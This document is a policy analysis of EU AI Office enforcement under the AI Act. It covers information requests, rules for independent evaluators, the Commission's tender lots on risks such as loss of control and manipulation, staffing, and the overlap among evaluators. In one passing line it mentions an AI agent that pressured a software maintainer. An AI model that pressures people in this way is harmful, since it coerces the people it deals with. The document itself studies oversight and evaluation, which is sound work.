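This power covers any systemic risk as the Act defines it, not only the four specified risks, so the Office could test a model for large-scale discrimination even if the provider had set that risk aside. The Office would then have to decide, as providers must, whether the risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities.

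Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to comply with its obligations, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can order safeguards against a systemic risk only if its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. So if the Office has no credible test for manipulation, it will struggle to order safeguards against it, even if the provider's own documents are worrying.

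The Commission can fine developers for breaches such as ignoring a request, giving misleading answers, refusing access or failing to carry out a required measure. Being persuasive doesn't make a model illegal, so in the example the Commission could fine the developer for neglecting its assessment, but not simply because the model changed voters' minds.

The Office has further powers over a developer's own chatbot, which the Act treats as an AI system. According to Mondaq, the Office can inspect the provider's premises and interview people there. These powers would help in a case about emotional dependence, where the evidence may lie in decisions about the app's design.

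Outsiders can prompt an investigation too. Companies that build on a model have a right to complain that its provider has broken the Act, and The Brussels Times reported that the Office has opened separate tools for complaints and whistleblowers. A firm that sells hiring software might be the first to notice that the underlying model marks down certain applicants. It would still have to connect this to one of the provider's duties, which is easier if the provider has identified discrimination as a systemic risk.

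### The requests of August 2026

The Office sent requests under Article 91 within a month of gaining its enforcement powers. Sources give two dates for the requests but are probably describing one event. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers and saw the process from their side, gives Monday 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, which may be when the news spread, since the Commission is unlikely to have sent formal letters on a Saturday. Separate mailings are a less likely explanation because Mondaq describes two sets of requests but gives both the same date.

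The first set covered safety, security, independent external evaluation and monitoring after release. The second, on copyright and summaries of training data, went to more than 30 companies that had neither published such summaries nor taken part in informal talks with the Office. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic-language news report of 11 October, instead links the 30-plus figure to safety and security measures. Mondaq's account is more specific and fits better with the small number of companies with systemic-risk models. Mätzler adds that these companies received extra questions on Article 55.

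None of these accounts mentions manipulation or discrimination. The reported questions concern procedures that apply to every risk, which is a sensible place to start for an authority that needs to find out what each company does before it can compare companies. The answers may still have covered manipulation and discrimination, since a request about external evaluation could reveal, for example, that nobody outside the company has tested a model for manipulation.

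Arab48 reported that the Commission was reviewing the replies, that Chinese companies were among the recipients, and that the requests didn't establish any breach. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Mondaq reports that Virkkunen has confirmed they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models.

The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler comments that they were not as simple as that suggests. The title could also mislead providers about their duties. Mondaq explains that, for AI systems, a company may decline to answer a "simple" request, though it can be fined for a misleading reply. For general-purpose models, a provider can be fined for ignoring a request under Article 91.

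### When a provider needs an outside evaluator

The AI Office doesn't have to do all the testing, because the Code requires providers to bring in independent external evaluators. Under Appendix 3.5 of the chapter by Samwald and colleagues, qualified outsiders must evaluate the model for each systemic risk, in addition to the provider's own tests. A provider is exempt if its model is "similarly safe or safer" for that risk, or if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint a qualified evaluator. In the second case, the provider must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

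The second exception matters more for manipulation than for biology. Several organisations specialise in testing what models know about viruses, but few have run persuasion experiments on an unreleased model. If a company searches for a suitable tester and finds none, it can lawfully release the model after only its own staff have tested it for manipulation. The exception is reasonable, because a rule that nobody could meet would block every release, but its effect depends on how strictly the Office defines "qualified" and "independent".

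On 15 July 2026, the AI Office presented 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Participants asked it to clarify the scoring and suggested ways to judge financial and management independence. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October, evaluators should have expertise in the risk and skill in evaluation, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Financial independence is difficult because a provider normally pays the evaluator it hires. An evaluator with twenty clients can more easily lose one, but a small group that depends on a single developer for most of its income may hesitate to write an unwelcome report.

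The Office chose participants for their record in evaluating general-purpose models or their published work on the subject, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (June 2026). These people know the practical problems best, but the requirements will also apply to them. A strict test of experience would protect them from newcomers, and a loose test of financial independence would reduce scrutiny of their financial ties. The criteria they discussed don't apply to experts the Commission may appoint for its own evaluations under Article 92.

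On 27 November the Office invited experts to another workshop, in January 2027, on "embedded" evaluation, in which outside evaluators work within a company for an extended period with access to internal models, staff and documents much like an employee's. The questions in the European Commission's *Call for participants* include which risks suit this method, who should grade the evaluators, and on what grounds a provider could delay or redact their findings. Hungary has gone further and proposed placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories, according to Martino Lena's article *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (2026).

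An embedded evaluator studying manipulation would benefit most from seeing how people use the model, which no outside test can show. The Office's examples of possible access include internal deployment logs, monitoring systems and incident records. Records of use by the public would be a valuable addition.

Martino Lena argues that the Office has little power over the definitions it enforces against, because providers decide what "safe" means, which results count as conclusive and when to stop testing. Embedding wouldn't solve this problem. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. This would be particularly useful for manipulation. Two companies can run the same persuasion experiment and reach opposite conclusions because only one counts a 10-point shift in opinion as alarming, and neither currently has to present that judgment as a choice.

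### What the Commission is buying

The Office also wants its own tests. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender for technical assistance on AI safety has six contracts, or lots. Five cover particular risks: CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation and sociotechnical risks. The sixth covers software, cloud infrastructure and methods for testing models as agents.

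The contractors on the five risk lots have similar tasks, though the scope varies. They hold workshops with the Office to produce a risk model, risk scenarios and thresholds. They then build new evaluation tools that are private to the Commission, and fit existing public tests into the same framework. They also write a standard procedure and a reporting template, and regularly brief the Office on new models, incidents and safeguards. On request, they run complex evaluations such as red-teaming (adversarial testing) and uplift studies.

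Keeping tests private stops developers from training their models on the questions, but it also stops outside researchers from checking whether the tests are any good. This matters more for manipulation, where researchers still disagree about what to measure, than for virology, where experts broadly agree on the right answers. The Office could publish the method and the validation results while keeping the scenarios secret.

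The thresholds may prove more valuable than the tools. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind has published a numerical threshold for manipulation. If a lot 4 workshop agreed on one, the Office would have a standard for judging Model Reports. It wouldn't bind providers, but they would have to explain why their own threshold was better.

The Commission planned this work before the Code was finished. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* described the six lots while the thirteen experts were still drafting, and put the total at €9.08 million. The formal notice, as shown in licitatia.ro's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), put it at €9.33 million, with bids due by 25 August 2025. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a LessWrong post encouraging applications, gives the planned value of the first five lots. These estimates predate the awards, and the final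 contracts may differ.

Two lead contractors have announced their roles. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, leads the CBRN lot for three years (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, 2026). Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on risk modelling. The subcontractors are Nemesys Insights, Equistamp and GovAI, a research centre on AI policy. FAR.AI will also do red-teaming as a subcontractor on lot 4.

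Technopolis Group, a policy consultancy, won the work on sociotechnical risks with TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. The work started in January 2026 and will continue until the end of 2028. The lead contractor on lot 4 and the winners of lots 2, 3 and 6 don't seem to have announced their roles.

| Lot | Subject | Planned value | Contractors that have announced their role |
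|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CBRN | €1.8 million | FAR.AI (lead), SecureBio, SaferAI, with subcontractors |
| 2 | Cyber offence | €2 million | None apparent |
| 3 | Loss of control | €1.8 million | None apparent |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | FAR.AI, as a subcontractor |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks | €1.2 million | Technopolis Group (lead), with partners |
| 6 | Testing of agents | About €1.1 million, if the total was €9.08 million | None apparent |

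Lots 4 and 5 are the smallest of the five risk lots. If lot 4 also runs for three years, its €1.2 million comes to €400,000 a year, enough for about four full-time people at €100,000 each. They would have to run the workshops, build the tools, write the briefings and be ready for evaluations at short notice.

If each participant cost €5, an experiment with 10,000 people, about the size of Google DeepMind's, would cost €50,000, so paying volunteers isn't the main obstacle. But the Office would need experiments in several EU countries, and some would have to follow people for months. The budget could pay for a few good experiments, though hardly for a new one every time a company releases a model.

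Lot 5 is stretched further, because the same amount has to cover a range of harms that might include unfair hiring software, dependence on chatbots and concentration of power. Five organisations and their academic advisers would share the equivalent of about four posts. They will have to choose only a few harms, much as providers do in open-ended identification, but unlike providers, they gain nothing from concluding that a harm isn't systemic.

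The fifth risk lot was deliberate. When the Commission announced in July 2026 that enforcement was about to begin, it listed the dangers that the most advanced providers must address. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the list included the four specified risks and "threats to fundamental rights". The Act's definition supports that longer list.

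### Staff, scientific advisers and results

The AI Office had 145 staff in six teams in July 2026, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The AI safety team had 38 people, and the regulation and compliance team had 34. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36 for the unit that uses the new powers, while Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that about 35 people work on enforcement. The counts probably differ because of which team each person counted and when. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the Office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

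The safety team has 38 people. That would be seven or eight for each of the five risk areas if they only evaluated models, but they also manage contractors, read Model Reports and prepare guidance. Touzet argues that the Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, and suggests cyber risks as a possible starting point. She adds that it shouldn't ignore biological risks and loss of control just because there has been no visible warning. Soares doesn't report her mentioning manipulation. SaferAI has an interest here because it works for the Office on lot 1, but Touzet's point about limited staff is hard to dispute.

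The Office can also consult the Scientific Panel. The European Commission (2025) set the panel's size at 60 and sought experts from several disciplines, who serve in a personal capacity. The panel's tasks include warning the Office about systemic risks, advising on which models carry them and helping develop evaluation methods, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *PIs Sahar & Maksym join EU AI Act* (2026). By the end of July 2026, the panel had held its first meeting, and the Office had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as Lead Scientific Adviser to support model testing.

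For manipulation, the panel's power to alert the Office may matter more than its advice. A member who found evidence that a model was shifting opinions in an unusual way could urge the panel to raise an alert, and the Office could then start its own evaluation without waiting for a provider's paperwork.

Publications so far concern how to test. In February 2026, for example, staff of the Office and the Joint Research Centre co-authored a paper in *Science* on how evaluations can provide useful information about risk without overburdening companies (summarised by the Commission in *New paper in Science*, 2026). They are right to ask this, because a regulator that demands every possible test will soon lose the argument that its demands are proportionate. But a paper on how much to test does not show how persuasive current models are.

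The Office has published no test results, but it may still have run tests. The Act protects trade secrets, and the Office may prefer to take a bad result to the developer first. It is also early, since the contractors started only in 2026 and the Office gained the power to demand access to a model in August. FAR.AI's contract includes assessments of frontier models, so tests for CBRN risks may come first.

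Still, a public body can publish in this field. The UK AI Security Institute supported Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of AI with human persuaders, and it reported on the agent that pressured a software maintainer. The AI Office could publish the results of persuasion experiments without revealing how a company built its model. If it doesn't, outsiders won't be able to tell whether manipulation's mandatory status has led the regulator to do any testing.

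### The same people in several roles

The people who wrote the Code, the contractors who build the Office's tests and the groups that test for developers and other governments overlap a good deal. Nine of the thirteen drafters worked on the Safety and Security chapter. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, also chaired the International Scientific Report that the chairs drew on for their list. Markus Anderljung works at GovAI, which is now a subcontractor on lot 1. Nitarshan Rajkumar helped set up the UK institute, where Alexander Zacherl also worked. Others had different backgrounds. Marietje Schaake had been a Dutch member of the European Parliament, and Matthias Samwald works at the Medical University of Vienna.

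The contractors have similar ties. SecureBio (2026) describes its work for the Commission as its second major government contract of this kind, after one from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It will fit its existing Virology Capabilities Test into the Commission's framework and develop new tests. OpenAI and Anthropic have reported results on SecureBio's virology questions when releasing models. SecureBio's questions could therefore inform both a developer's decision to release a model and the EU's check on that decision.

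SaferAI has also worked for the British government. According to Find a Tender, the UK's procurement site, it received a contract in October 2025 to review the UK institute's risk assessment methods. The British authorities awarded the contract without a competition, "for technical reasons", and received one tender. GovAI has a third role, because the Office cites GovAI's white paper on embedded evaluation as an example in the November call. Apollo Research does too. The Office also recommends its principles for such evaluations, and Apollo has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic.

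All this happened in the open, and none of it is evidence of improper influence. Most of these groups would probably like stricter rules for developers, and several are paid to find faults in models. The Code uses "independent" to mean independent of the provider, so an organisation can meet that standard while sharing nearly all its assumptions with the people who test for the provider.

Evaluators who share assumptions tend to make the same mistakes. If a company, the UK institute and the AI Office all use the same test and it misses something, three clean results are little more evidence than one. There is also a risk when a contractor knows the Commission's private evaluations and works for a developer. It has to keep that knowledge out of its work for the developer, and even honest staff could let it influence them.

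The Scientific Panel could bring in other views, but its composition is harder to judge. Two of its 60 members, Sahar Abdelnabi and Maksym Andriushchenko of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, do technical research on AI safety and security, which puts them close to the existing field. But two members are a small sample, and the Commission asked for people from several disciplines.

The tender may influence the tests more than the choice of contractor does. It specifies risk models, scenarios, thresholds, red-teaming and uplift studies for all five risk areas, with allowance for differences in scope. These methods come from work on weapons and cyberattacks, and they are poorly suited to harms that arise from ordinary use, such as dependence on a chatbot.

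The sociotechnical lot has nevertheless brought in organisations that don't appear on the CBRN lot. TNO is a Dutch public research organisation, Algorithm Audit examines how algorithms treat people, and Technopolis evaluates public policy. Technopolis already knows the subject from helping the Office prepare the Code, but the consortium looks unlike the groups that developers usually invite to test a model before release. So a different category of risk does seem to attract different testers, most clearly for harms outside the four specified risks.

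### Is there anyone else to ask?

The usual defence of this overlap is that expertise is scarce. Few people can design a safe experiment on biological weapons or run a large test on an unreleased model, and a regulator that excluded everyone with ties to the field would be left with beginners. Kai Zenner, a European Parliament adviser who helped draft the Act, has made a related point about national authorities. According to the Future of Life Institute, he said that most member states lack money and are losing technical staff to better-paid jobs in technology companies, and that regulators need "real experts".

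The single tender for SaferAI's British contract fits this picture, but the UK institute received 18 tenders when it looked for a partner to help evaluate cyber and autonomous capabilities, according to Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*. Some of the 18 bidders may not have been good, and the number doesn't show how many groups could test for manipulation or discrimination. But it suggests that groups beyond the familiar names come forward when governments offer money for a well-defined task.

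Funding can also increase the number of qualified testers. A British scheme to commission outside evaluations aims to "massively increase the number of evaluations" that the institute can use (Contracts Finder, 2025), and the EU lots could have a similar effect. If the lot 4 team trains people to run persuasion experiments on new models, providers can hire some of them as external evaluators. It would then be harder for a company to avoid the Code's requirement for outside testing of manipulation by claiming that it couldn't find a qualified evaluator.

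A young organisation that depends on one contract with the Commission may be reluctant to criticise the Commission, and when that funding ends its most likely customers will be the developers. Longer contracts and grants for university groups would reduce this pressure. People who work closely with a company for years also tend to adopt its staff's point of view. Rotating evaluators, which the AI Office has put on the agenda for its January workshop, would help with this.

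Expertise in manipulation is less scarce than the list of contractors suggests. Political scientists and psychologists have measured persuasion for decades, and they ran many of the experiments the field now relies on. Most of them have never red-teamed a model or handled a company's confidential weights, so a scoring system that rewards experience with general-purpose models would rank them below organisations that have done both but have never run an experiment on voters. The Office could avoid this by scoring each team as a whole, so that a university group and a technical tester could qualify together.
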